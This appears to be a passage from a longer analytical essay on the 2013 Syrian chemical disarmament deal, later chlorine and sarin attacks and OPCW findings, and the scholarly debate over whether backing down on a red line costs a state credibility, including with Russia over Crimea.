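Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, the day the United States and Russia announced their agreement, and the treaty took effect for Syria a month later. On 27 September the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2118, which called for Syria's disarmament by mid-2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, had to find, collect and destroy the weapons during a civil war.

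Syria first declared its chemicals, 26 locations and 27 production facilities, and inspectors checked the declaration. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014. Offshore destruction finished on 18 August that year, according to a timeline in *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin. The OPCW eliminated more than 1,200 tonnes in all, and The Century Foundation calls the mission an astounding success as a disarmament operation. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities.

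Syria's declaration was false. Inspectors have raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved seven, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By October 2024 Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, admitting to parts of the programme that it had left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). The government also used its control over the inspectors' security and movements to hinder them, according to *Red Line Revisited* (Singh, 2016), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

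In any deal of this kind, inspectors can weigh what a government hands over, but they would have to search the whole country to show that nothing is left.

Resolution 2118 was also meant to deal with Syrian violations of the deal. The American-Russian agreement said the Security Council "should impose measures" in response to violations, and in the resolution the Council decided that it would. But the Council would still have to agree on the measures, and Russia could veto them.

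### Chlorine

On 11 April 2014, before the removal was complete, activists in the village of Kafr Zita reported that a military helicopter had dropped poison gas. Many similar reports followed from that part of northern Syria. The gas was chlorine, carried in canisters inside "barrel bombs", which are large metal drums filled with explosives.

The deal could take away Assad's sarin but hardly the country's chlorine, which industry needs to purify water and make plastics. The Convention forbids the use of chlorine as a weapon, but the OPCW had not considered it part of Syria's weapons programme.

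The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission at the end of April. Reports of attacks fell sharply from May to July and picked up again in August. The mission could establish that someone had used a chemical but had no mandate to identify who, so in August 2015 the Security Council created a panel to do that. By early 2017 the panel had blamed Assad's forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one attack with mustard gas.

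Britain and France then drafted a resolution to ban helicopter sales to the Syrian government and impose sanctions on several officials. Russia had voted for Resolution 2118 and for the panel, but its deputy foreign minister called sanctions "categorically unacceptable", and Russia and China vetoed the draft in February 2017. The United States had imposed its own sanctions on several Syrian commanders that January. In November, Russia ended the panel with another veto. The UN had held an inquiry but, despite the promise in Resolution 2118, had imposed no penalty.

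The panel's four cases are a small fraction of the likely total. Schneider and Lütkefend collected 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336. They accepted a report only if it had at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones, and their strongest grade required confirmation by a competent international body or three highly reliable sources. They attribute 98% of the accepted attacks to Assad's forces, and at least 89% involved chlorine. Much of their evidence came from groups working in rebel areas, but they rejected nearly a third of the reports and suspect that the true number of attacks is higher.

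Their most quoted finding is that about 90% of the attacks came after August 2013. This doesn't show that the deal led to more attacks, because their count covers only eight months before Ghouta and more than four and a half years after it. Ten per cent of 336 is about 34 attacks, or roughly four a month before Ghouta, and the remaining 302 come to between five and six a month afterwards. Reporting was also haphazard in the early years, so the count probably missed more of the early attacks. On these numbers, the deal neither reduced the frequency of chemical attacks nor clearly raised it.

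### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun in Idlib province. Under the disarmament deal, Assad was not supposed to have any sarin. Three days later the United States, now under President Trump, fired missiles at a Syrian airbase.

The strike did not stop Assad's forces from using chemical weapons. They kept firing improvised chlorine rockets around Damascus until their final offensive there in early 2018. On 7 April 2018, exactly a year after the American strike, two canisters of chlorine hit residential buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town outside the capital. The gas sank into a basement where families were sheltering from the bombardment, and at least 43 people died. By Schneider and Lütkefend's count, this was the government's 324th confirmed chemical attack. A week later, the United States, Britain and France struck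 several government sites.

| Attack | Chemical | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Sarin | Disarmament deal | Chlorine attacks from April 2014 |
| Villages in Idlib, 2014 and 2015 | Chlorine | UN inquiry, American sanctions on commanders | More chlorine, then sarin |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | American missiles at one airbase | More chlorine |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | American, British and French missiles | No confirmed attack by January 2019 |

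Chemical attacks fell after the 2018 strikes. Schneider and Lütkefend's data, which run to January 2019, include no confirmed attack after Douma. The earlier average was five or more a month, so nine months without a confirmed attack are unlikely to be chance. But Assad was also running out of rebel-held areas to attack. His forces took Douma within days, and the Damascus area had accounted for 123 of the 336 attacks. The northwest, where another 123 had taken place, remained largely in rebel hands, so a shortage of targets can't fully explain the drop.

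Later evidence makes the pattern slightly less clear. By May 2020 GPPi had raised its count to 349 confirmed attacks out of 519 reported, though some of the additions may be older attacks confirmed late. The American government also accused Assad's forces of using chlorine in Latakia province in May 2019. The 2018 strikes probably contributed to the decline. It is harder to credit the 2017 strike, unless it made Assad more careful with sarin.

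### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed known chemical weapons stocks so that they would not "fall into the hands of radicals", in the words of its foreign minister, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria's new government cooperated with the OPCW, whose teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. The teams had information on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 Assad had declared.

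By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 sites. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors left Syria in March 2026 because of the war over Iran and returned that spring. In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents.

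In June 2026 Syria declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November they identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

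Assad evidently kept the means to deliver nerve agent throughout the years when he claimed to have disarmed. The American delegate told the Security Council that the 42 bombs resembled those used at Khan Shaykhun and that the rockets resembled those fired at Ghouta. The bombs were empty, so they do not add to the tonnage of poison that Assad is known to have hidden.

Nobody has yet established how much chemical agent Assad kept, or whether the sarin used in 2017 was old stock or a new batch. The OPCW says the 19 unresolved issues involve "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared. Russia's delegate urged the inspectors' supporters to "cool their ardour" until someone had examined the finds properly, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia protected Assad at the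 UN for years, so it is a poor judge here, and the new Syrian government has itself declared the weapons.

### The case for the deal

Derek Chollet, an assistant secretary of defence under Obama, called the deal an "ugly win" that "made us all safer". His best evidence is the Pentagon's estimate that bombing could destroy 25 to 30% of the stockpile, which would be 300 to 360 of the 1,200 tonnes that Syria later handed over. The deal removed all 1,200 tonnes, and no American pilot had to fly over Syria.

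Assad's cheating does not reverse this comparison. Under the generous assumption that bombers could have destroyed 30% of all his weapons, including the hidden ones, bombing would have removed more than the deal's 1,200 tonnes only if he had more than 4,000 tonnes in total. He would have had to hide more than 2,800 tonnes, over twice what he declared, and inspectors have reported nothing close to that.

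Removing the weapons also prevented deaths. At Ghouta, less than half a tonne of sarin killed hundreds of people in a few hours. By contrast, Schneider and Lütkefend found records of 188 people killed directly by chlorine, less than one per attack. Kerry's worry about Islamic State and the depots was realistic, because the group seized large parts of Syria in summer 2014, as the OPCW was finishing its work.

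The deal is also a rare case in which compellence worked better than deterrence. In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, Knopf (2019) calls Syria's surrender of much of its stockpile a partial success for compellence, but counts several failures of deterrence.

Assad probably went along with the deal partly because it required little of him. He gave up weapons that had nearly led to an American strike, but kept the aircraft, artillery and chlorine he was using to fight the war. The demand was also far clearer than Obama's original warning about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. It came with a treaty, a timetable and inspectors, while American destroyers waited offshore.

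### The case against it

Critics reply that the threatened strike was never mainly meant to destroy chemical stocks. In the 2013 blog post *So Which Is It?*, Moller quotes a Washington Post report that the attack would probably hit the Syrian air force and its bases rather than the scattered chemical sites. Damage to the air force would have mattered later, because Assad's forces dropped 92% of their chemical munitions from the air in the northwest and around Aleppo, where 178 of the 336 confirmed attacks took place. Aircraft, mainly helicopters, therefore probably delivered about half of all the chemical attacks in the war. Schneider and Lütkefend wanted any future strike to make the helicopter fleet a primary target because the same helicopters also dropped ordinary barrel bombs.

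The deal also made Assad a partner, because the OPCW needed his officials' help to reach the depots. The United States therefore had to stop pressing, at least implicitly, for his overthrow during the removal. By early 2014, according to The Century Foundation, his supporters felt safer and the opposition had lost hope of winning with Western help. Singh of The Washington Institute, a think tank, reports the argument that the deal gave Assad a badly needed lifeline by sparing him any American intervention, not just the planned strike.

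Worst of all, on this view, Assad learned how much gas he could use without provoking an American attack. Sarin that killed hundreds had brought him to the edge of war with the United States, while chlorine attacks that killed a few people at a time led only to investigations. Chlorine was useful partly because its low death toll kept most attacks out of the headlines. It still injured more than 5,000 people and drove families out of the basements where they were sheltering from shells. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that it helped break the resistance of rebel towns, and that Assad succeeded in using it for strategic ends.

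The critics are right about what Assad learned, but they have more trouble showing that a strike in 2013 would have taught him anything different. A few days of missile strikes would not have grounded his helicopters for five years, and Russia or Iran could have replaced some of the losses. The 2017 strike came quickly after a clear crossing of the red line, and more chlorine attacks followed. A much heavier attack might have worked better, but Obama had ruled out a prolonged campaign.

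The United States had more than one decision to make, though the two sides tend to argue as if it had only one. Accepting the deal in 2013 did not oblige it to tolerate chlorine attacks in 2014. For the first few months of those attacks it had a strong reason to hold back, since an American strike could have stranded the inspectors and the remaining chemicals. That reason had mostly gone after August 2014, but the chlorine attacks continued for more than two and a half years before American missiles hit one of Assad's airbases.

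## Does backing down cost a state its credibility?

In 1965 a US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Scholars disagree about whether such a reputation exists, and the dispute became public in 2013, when Obama had to decide whether to enforce his red line in Syria. Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham argued that inaction would weaken American credibility with adversaries everywhere. Several academics and columnists replied that political science research had shown this fear to be groundless.

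They disagreed about how much harm publicly backing down would do. If it would do a lot, Obama had a reason to strike even though missiles could destroy little of the sarin.

Jon Western, writing on Duck of Minerva, went further than most sceptics. If a failed bluff does no harm, he suggested, a president may as well bluff, since the threat might work and would do less harm than a war. The political scientist James Fearon criticised this kind of reasoning in The Monkey Cage's *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013). Many sceptics were telling presidents never to threaten force unless they would follow through, and never to use force just for the sake of credibility. But a president who follows the second piece of advice will act the same way whether or not he has made a threat, so a rival learns nothing new from his threats. Fearon still thought a president should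 accept the damage from backing down rather than fight a ruinous war over an old promise.

### Present power and interests

In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Daryl Press tested whether leaders judge a threat by the threatener's record of keeping its word or by its current power and what it has at stake. He read American and British government records from 1958 to 1962, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin and then let his deadlines pass. Western officials should have believed him less each time if past conduct mattered most, but more if power did, because Soviet power was growing.

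American officials believed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more after four years of Soviet bluffs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union threatened to attack Berlin if the United States used force against Cuba, and American officials took the threat seriously.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found a similar pattern in German records from the 1930s: German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured those countries, and dismissed the threats once it favoured Germany. The most famous example of lost credibility comes from the same decade. In 1939 Hitler said, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich," referring to the 1938 conference at which Britain and France had let him annex part of Czechoslovakia. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* contrasts this remark with Press's finding that Hitler and his generals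 reasoned largely from the military balance.

The Western officials in Press's study worried constantly about their own reputation while ignoring Khrushchev's. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* suggests this is because leaders assume their opponents are inherently more aggressive and irrational. Leaders who assume this would expect an enemy to exploit any retreat, and would stay on guard even after the enemy backed down.

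The Berlin records are strong evidence against the idea that each bluff makes the next threat less believable, but weaker evidence that bluffs don't hurt credibility at all. Soviet power was rising throughout, which could have hidden a smaller loss of credibility from the missed deadlines.

### How observers explain a retreat

In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and compared the predictions of deterrence theory with those of social psychology. Under deterrence theory, a state that backs down in one crisis looks weak in the next. In Mercer's account, the effect depends on how observers explain the retreat. They will expect the state to back down again if they attribute the retreat to its character, but will expect nothing in particular if they attribute it to circumstances, because circumstances change.

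People tend to blame other people's character for conduct they dislike and to credit circumstances for conduct they like, as NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, explains. Rivals and allies want different things from a state, so they should draw different conclusions from the same act:

| Observer | If the state stands firm | If the state backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Dislikes it and blames character: a reputation for resolve | Likes it and credits circumstances: no reputation |
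| Ally | Likes it and credits circumstances: no reputation | Dislikes it and blames character: a reputation for weakness |

On this theory, Assad would have attributed Obama's change of course to the British vote, the hostile Congress and the war-weary public. An ally that had wanted the strike would have decided that Obama was weak, so complaints from allies would be a poor guide to what rivals think.

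Mercer applied his argument to Syria in a May 2013 article that *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes at length. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, believed that America's allies were close to panic over whether the United States would act. According to Mercer, the French were afraid that the Americans were so resolute that they would start a major war over an unimportant place. Acheson later feared that China's leaders thought the United States weak, but Mao Zedong believed that it meant to destroy his revolution. Mercer also cites Ted Hopf, who found that Soviet officials were surprised that the United States had sacrificed so much in Vietnam and did not think it irresolute for abandoning the country.

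The Korean example can't show how a retreat would have affected American credibility, because the United States fought. Vietnam is a better test, though the Americans left only after years of fighting and heavy losses, which had already shown considerable resolve. Mercer ended his article by declaring that "reputations do not matter". His theory is more moderate, since it allows that rivals may see a state as resolute while its allies see it as unreliable.

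### Counting the challenges that followed

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, argue that sceptics were wrong to look for the effects of reputation in what leaders say during a crisis. Once a crisis has begun, leaders talk about fresh evidence, such as troop movements and diplomatic messages, but earlier disputes have already shaped their view of how much the other side cares. An official who wrote that Khrushchev had a lot at stake in Berlin may have reached that view partly from how he had behaved before. Past conduct should matter more before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start one.

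Their statistical study in the journal *International Organization* tests this using 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they asked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted the potential target as having backed down if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force. They gave this the most weight in the following year and reduced the weight to zero over a decade. They adjusted for relative power, distance, alliances, type of government and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

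| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival it had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, against not in ten years (new challenges over territory only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

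Yielding in a non-territorial dispute had no statistically clear effect on later territorial challenges. A change of leader made no clear difference, so a new president would inherit the old one's reputation.

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain rejected this reading in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016). She objected that the study measures who won and lost, not what anyone believed about resolve. Perhaps countries that lose disputes are weak, and weak countries attract challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had partly dealt with this by adjusting for power. In one test they also compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, which rules out permanent weakness as the explanation, and the effect remained. But a country that suddenly weakens might both yield and face a new challenge for that reason. The figure for territory needs extra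 caution because a neighbour that has just gained one strip of land may come back for the next.

These results are also hard to apply to red lines, because the study counts states that gave in to someone else's demand. Obama instead withdrew his own threat in exchange for the chemical weapons that Assad had declared. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that observers could see this as weakness or as successful pressure.

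If the effect is real, it gives a rough way to estimate B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any hostile country normally has a 2% chance each year of challenging a state, and that a challenge does the state 50 of harm. If backing down doubles a rival's chance in the first year, and the effect fades evenly over a decade, it adds 0.11 expected challenges, or 5.5 of harm. A 60% rise for a hostile onlooker, fading the same way, adds 3.3. The state in the opening section would lose 30 by striking over a crossing that did it 12 of harm, so it strikes only if B is more than 18. B is 15.4 with three hostile onlookers and 18.7 with four, so the state strikes only if there are at least four.

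Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's advice centers on the number of potential challengers. They think reputation matters most to a country like the United States, which has commitments in several regions and cannot concentrate its forces in all of them at once. Schelling wrote that losing 30,000 Americans in Korea to preserve the country's standing with Moscow was "undoubtedly worth it", but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo doubt that a similar sacrifice would be justified today.

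### What Milosevic and Saddam expected

Press, Mercer and Hopf drew their evidence from great powers before the world wars and from nuclear rivals in the Cold War. In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2015) object that neither looks much like the United States confronting Syria. They also complain that the sceptics attacked the theory that past conduct alone decides whether a threat is believable, which almost nobody holds. Harvey and Mitton's own cases all set the United States against a much weaker opponent: Bosnia from 1992 to 1995, Kosovo in 1998 and 1999, Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Syria. In each case, they compared what the Americans did in one confrontation with what the opponent did in the next.

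In Bosnia they found more than a dozen such exchanges. Violence rose when the United States and its allies failed to respond to a provocation, and stayed under control when they mobilised forces or bombed. The last exchange began in August 1995, when a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed 37 people and NATO launched a large air campaign. The Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, accepted two of NATO's three main demands but refused to pull his heavy weapons back from the city. NATO had ended earlier bombing campaigns too soon. It paused this one on 1 September but resumed it on 5 September, and by 14 September Serb leaders had agreed to withdraw the weapons.

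Harvey and Mitton think Mladic held out because of NATO's record and gave in once NATO had changed it. That is possible, but the bombs were also destroying his forces, so Press could equally well explain the surrender by NATO's power at the time.

The Kosovo case is more persuasive because it includes the opponent's own words. In late 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, that he faced massive bombing. "I'm sure that the bombing will be very polite," Milosevic replied. NATO's earlier campaign in Bosnia had been fairly limited, but this time it bombed for 78 days before he gave in.

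Scholars on both sides of the debate cite Iraq as evidence. Pfundstein Chamberlain found that the United States carried out every compellent threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet most such threats after the Cold War failed. In 2003, for example, Saddam Hussein resisted even though he believed that the Americans would attack. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answer that Saddam had seen the United States leave Lebanon after losing marines there in 1983, stop short of Baghdad in 1991 and leave Somalia in 1993, and had concluded that it would not accept the casualties needed to overthrow him.

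These accounts are compatible because a state can have separate reputations for starting wars and for finishing them. Saddam expected the United States to start a war but not to finish it. The "unbelievably small" attack on Syria that Kerry described would have confirmed only that Americans were willing to launch missiles. The record Pfundstein Chamberlain compiled also contains no broken threats, so it can't show how breaking one affects credibility.

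Harvey and Mitton's reading of Syria is the least secure. They point out that the United States had little at stake there, so by Press's theory its threat should have failed, but Assad agreed to disarm. They credit the earlier wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Libya, which gave Assad and Putin reason to fear that a small strike would grow. That is plausible, but they cite no Syrian or Russian records to support it. They also argue that Assad gassed Ghouta partly because the United States had let smaller attacks go unpunished. They therefore use America's past conduct to explain both his defiance and his concession. Harvey and Mitton admit that, with this method, a scholar who doesn't fix the weight of each factor in advance can explain any outcome afterwards by choosing a different mixture.

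### Whose reputation, and for what?

Researchers disagree partly because they look for reputation in different places. Rivals may attach it to a leader, a state or a type of issue, and researchers can rarely separate these in historical cases. When a president backs down, for example, the president and the state acquire the same record. Survey experiments can separate leader from state by describing two countries with identical histories and giving one of them a new leader. Recent research increasingly finds that reputations attach to both leaders and states.

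Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's domestic choices may influence foreign expectations as much as past foreign policy does. They tested this partly with conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented leaders whose histories vary at random. Researchers compare the answers to estimate how much each item of a leader's history changes what people expect in a crisis.

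Survey experiments show that people draw conclusions from a leader's past conduct when told about it. But respondents have only a few facts to go on, and the researcher has made the leader's history one of them. A defence minister also has intelligence reports, satellite pictures and the views of advisers, so past conduct may matter much less.

The similarity between cases also explains some of the disagreement. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, noted that Britain had preferred negotiation to force since the Suez crisis of 1956. It had also abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. He took the Falklands for another colony that Britain would give up, but the British saw the islands differently and fought for them. Britain's record encouraged the attack only because Argentina thought the cases were alike. A scholar who looked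 only at the crisis after the invasion would have missed this reasoning.

Observers can also tell when backing down in one case is relevant to another. Harvey and Mitton quote Downs and Jones's argument that a NATO failure in Kosovo would not have made Western Europe doubt the alliance, but would have worried small states that believed NATO valued them about as much as Kosovo. In *Selling Schelling Short*, Mitton (2015) argues that even Schelling thought the importance of reputation depended on circumstances, and that critics mistook his remarks about the Soviet Union for a general law. In Mitton's account, reputation matters most when the same two states expect to keep confronting each other, and when a third country faces a very similar crisis.

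### Red lines that nobody tests

A selection problem can hide a large effect of reputation in studies of crises. Rivals mostly test the red lines they already doubt, and a line they respect leaves no crisis to study.

Suppose states that have usually carried out their threats draw 100 red lines, and states that have often backed down draw another 100. In each group, 80 concern important issues and 20 concern minor ones. Every target correctly estimates the chance of punishment and, like the rival in the opening section, crosses if that chance is below 25%.

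| Record of the state | Issue | Lines drawn | Chance of punishment | Lines crossed | Crossings punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Important | 80 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Minor | 20 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Poor | Important | 80 | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Poor | Minor | 20 | 10% | 20 | 2 |

A good record doubles the chance of punishment on both kinds of issue. But a researcher who studies only crossings will find that states with good records punished 20% of them (4 of 20) and states with poor records punished 18% (18 of 100), and would conclude that a state's record makes almost no difference. The main benefit of a good record is the 80 important lines that nobody crossed, which are missing from her data.

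The same problem makes threats in general look emptier than they are. In this example, states punish only 22 of 120 crossings, yet 80 of the 200 lines hold without any use of force. North Korea, Iran and Syria are well-known cases largely because they crossed lines, so they are a poor sample for judging how often red lines work.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoid much of this difficulty because their data include years in which nobody challenged a state. But governments also choose when to yield. If they yield mainly when they are already vulnerable, some of the later challenges would have come even if they had stood firm.

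### How far the damage spreads

The evidence suggests that backing down can damage a state's credibility, depending on the circumstances. A state that backs down is more likely to face another challenge from the same rival, and the effect seems strongest when the issue is similar. Onlookers also learn from it, but less than the rival does. Once a crisis begins, a state's current power and interests probably matter more than its past actions. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a 2021 review article by Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, describes recent books as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters under certain conditions. Yarhi-Milo is a party to the dispute, so this assessment deserves some caution.

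On this view, Obama's decision mainly weakened later American warnings to Assad about gas. It should have done least harm to old commitments elsewhere, such as the defence of South Korea. In a 2013 article quoted in Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013), Press and his colleague Jennifer Lind said it "strains credulity" that Kim Jong Un would take American reluctance in Syria as permission to conquer a major ally. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is a harder case, because Russia had taken part in the Syrian crisis but the issue was different.

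Press and Mercer would reject even this limited version, at least as an account of how rivals judge a threat during a crisis. Politicians such as McCain and Graham, by contrast, expect backing down to damage a state's credibility with every enemy. The journalist Fareed Zakaria was among the commentators who dismissed the credibility argument in 2013. In a March 2026 column about President Trump's own threats, he recalled how Republicans had attacked Obama over Syria (Zakaria, in *Trump's red lines mean nothing now*).

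Pfundstein Chamberlain is closer to the conditional view than her dispute with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggests. She accepts that rivals would stop listening to a United States that never followed through on anything, but thinks it foolish to intervene mainly to protect a reputation. Harvey and Mitton also call it foolish to fight solely for reputation. The remaining disagreement matters most when a strike is almost worth ordering on its merits, because even a small B could then decide whether to order it.

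## Did the Syrian episode embolden Russia and other rivals?

French aircraft were hours away from joining the attack on Syria when Obama put it off, and President François Hollande later blamed that decision for Russia's wars. Vinocur's *Europeans dither on defense while Putin laughs* reported a 2014 radio interview in which Hollande suggested that Russia might never have seized Crimea from Ukraine if the strike had gone ahead. In October 2016 he said outright that the retreat had looked like weakness and "that's what provoked the crisis in Ukraine, the illegal annexation of Crimea" and the situation in Syria at the time. Schneiderman (2016) quotes these remarks from The Wall Street Journal.

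Other officials agreed. Laurent Fabius, France's foreign minister during the crisis, called the episode a turning point for "Ukraine, Crimea and the world" (The New York Times, *A Turning Point for Syrian War, and U.S. Credibility*, 2016). Robert Gates, defence secretary under Bush and then Obama, thought it had hurt Obama's credibility well beyond the Middle East (Watching America, *Obama Too Diplomatic in Syria?*, 2016). Chuck Hagel, defence secretary at the time, said "Our adversaries were watching this", as the historian Hal Brands quoted him in Bloomberg Opinion. The former Israeli minister Natan Sharansky traced even Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine back to Syria (The New York Sun, *Ukraine War Began With American Weakness on Syria*).

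They claim that if the United States had struck Syria in 2013, Russia would have been less likely to seize Crimea in 2014, send its own forces to Syria in 2015, and invade the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Hollande went further by saying "provoked," which makes the retreat the main cause. Even the weaker claim is true only if Vladimir Putin learned something from Syria that he didn't already believe, and would otherwise have decided differently.

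In these remarks, none of the officials cited a Russian document or a conversation with Putin; they inferred his reasoning from the order of events. Hollande knew Putin from negotiating with him over Ukraine, but he was not a reliable judge of Putin's plans. Interviewed for a book, he said Putin wanted to pocket Crimea and had "nothing else to do" in Ukraine (UNIAN's *Putin wants to pocket Crimea, nothing else, Hollande says*). France had also wanted the strike, and according to Mercer's theory, a disappointed ally will see weakness whether or not the rival does. Some in the press suspected Fabius of deflecting criticism from France's own failures in the region.

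### Crimea, 2014

In 2013 Putin wanted much more than Crimea. *A New Cold War?* quotes Michael McFaul, the American ambassador in Moscow until February 2014, as saying that Putin was trying to bring all of Ukraine into his Eurasian Economic Union, a planned bloc of former Soviet states. For a while Putin seemed to be succeeding. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, dropped an agreement with the European Union, and in December Putin promised him a $15 billion loan and cheaper gas. But Yanukovych's choice set off mass protests in Kyiv. In late February 2014 he signed a deal with opposition leaders and fled within hours. Less than a week later, Russian soldiers without insignia began taking over Crimea, and Russia annexed it in March.

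The fall of Yanukovych, Putin's ally in Kyiv, explains the timing of Russia's move against Ukraine much better than the American pause over Syria does. Supporters of the Syrian explanation point to the timing, and the Middle East Institute's *Syria “What If” May Haunt Obama* notes that Russia moved within seven months of the pause. But Putin waited half a year after the pause, and then acted within days of Yanukovych's fall.

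Most accounts describe Putin's decision to move into Ukraine as a reaction to a shock. Officials and analysts told The New York Times (*Russia's Move Into Ukraine Said to Be Born in Shadows*, 2014) that the strategy emerged haphazardly over about a week and that Putin acted out of a sense of betrayal by the West. McFaul similarly told Defense One (2014) that Putin had long suspected the United States of overthrowing governments it disliked, but had still done business with it, including on Syria's chemical weapons. McFaul said that when Yanukovych fled, Putin concluded that the Americans had duped him again and stopped caring what they thought. On this account, Putin was angry that the United States had too much power, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Syria had taught him to despise American weakness.

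McFaul has described the decision differently over time. In a March 2014 interview, Los Angeles Times' *Michael McFaul*, he called it "a cost-benefit analysis". Three years later, in Frontline's *Michael McFaul*, he said Putin had acted "very emotionally, reactively". Both may be true, since Putin may have wanted to hit back out of anger and chosen Crimea because he expected few consequences there. If he did weigh the consequences, Syria could have influenced his judgment.

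The political scientist Daniel Treisman adds a more specific motive in *Why Putin took Crimea*. Drawing partly on interviews in Moscow, he concludes that Putin improvised the seizure because he feared losing the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, on the Crimean coast. *Putin's Choices* disputes that this fear made annexation an obvious response. Russia's lease on the base ran until 2042, and the new government in Kyiv had not cancelled it.

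There are also signs of preparation before Yanukovych fell. According to the chronology in *Roots of Russia's War in Ukraine*, a pro-Russian party in Crimea announced "self-defense units" on 24 January, and a local leader proposed on 4 February that the Crimean parliament appeal to Russia for support. These steps weaken the case for pure improvisation, but they add little support for the Syrian explanation because they followed the growth of the protests in Kyiv.

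The best evidence for a link is John W. Parker's *Understanding Putin Through a Middle Eastern Looking Glass* (2015), a study for the US National Defense University. Parker visited Moscow repeatedly between 2010 and 2015 and talked with about 20 Russian specialists, including diplomats and former senior officials. He concludes that Putin's experience in the Middle East "gave him the confidence to annex Crimea". By early February 2014, Putin seemed to be having a run of successes. In Parker's view, Putin's UN veto and arms shipments to Assad had discouraged an American attack, and leaders across the region were treating Russia as a power again.

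Parker's sources are anonymous, and he doesn't claim that any of them helped make the decision. His study also shows how little even well-connected people in Moscow could foresee. It came out in July 2015 with the judgement that Russia "will not put boots on the ground anywhere" in the Middle East, about two months before Russian forces began fighting in Syria. The confidence he describes came from several years of successful Russian diplomacy. An American strike would have weakened it somewhat, but Putin would still have had his loan deal with Yanukovych and would still have lost Ukraine in February.

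Obama told Goldberg that this theory was "easily disposed of". Nobody considered George W. Bush too cautious about using force, he said, yet Putin "went into Georgia on Bush's watch" in 2008, while the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq. Obama said Putin had invaded Ukraine because he was about to lose control of a client state. He argued that Ukraine mattered far more to Russia than to the United States, that both governments knew this, and that military action elsewhere would not have changed it.

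Russia's attack on Georgia shows that a recent American record of invading countries isn't enough to keep Russia from attacking a neighbour, but it doesn't rule out that such a record has some deterrent effect. Obama cited the troops in Iraq as proof that America was willing to fight, but a Russian planner could have concluded that American forces were already committed elsewhere. McFaul's longer list of cases is more persuasive. He notes that the United States had no good military options when Moscow used force in Eastern Europe in 1956, 1968, 2008 or 2014. None of the presidents in those years went to war over it, though their reputations were very different.

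Syria probably mattered little here, and the first inequality in the opening section helps explain why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Crimea was worth 50 to Putin and that a war with the United States would have done Russia 500 of harm. He would take Crimea as long as he put the chance of war below 10%. Ukraine was not in NATO, and nobody in Washington was proposing to fight for it, so suppose he put the chance at 1%. If a strike on Syria had doubled that to 2%, the expected harm would have risen from 5 to 10, and he would still have gone ahead. Sanctions were a likelier punishment, but he could not have judged from a strike on Syria whether Germany would agree to them.

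### Russia's intervention in Syria, 2015

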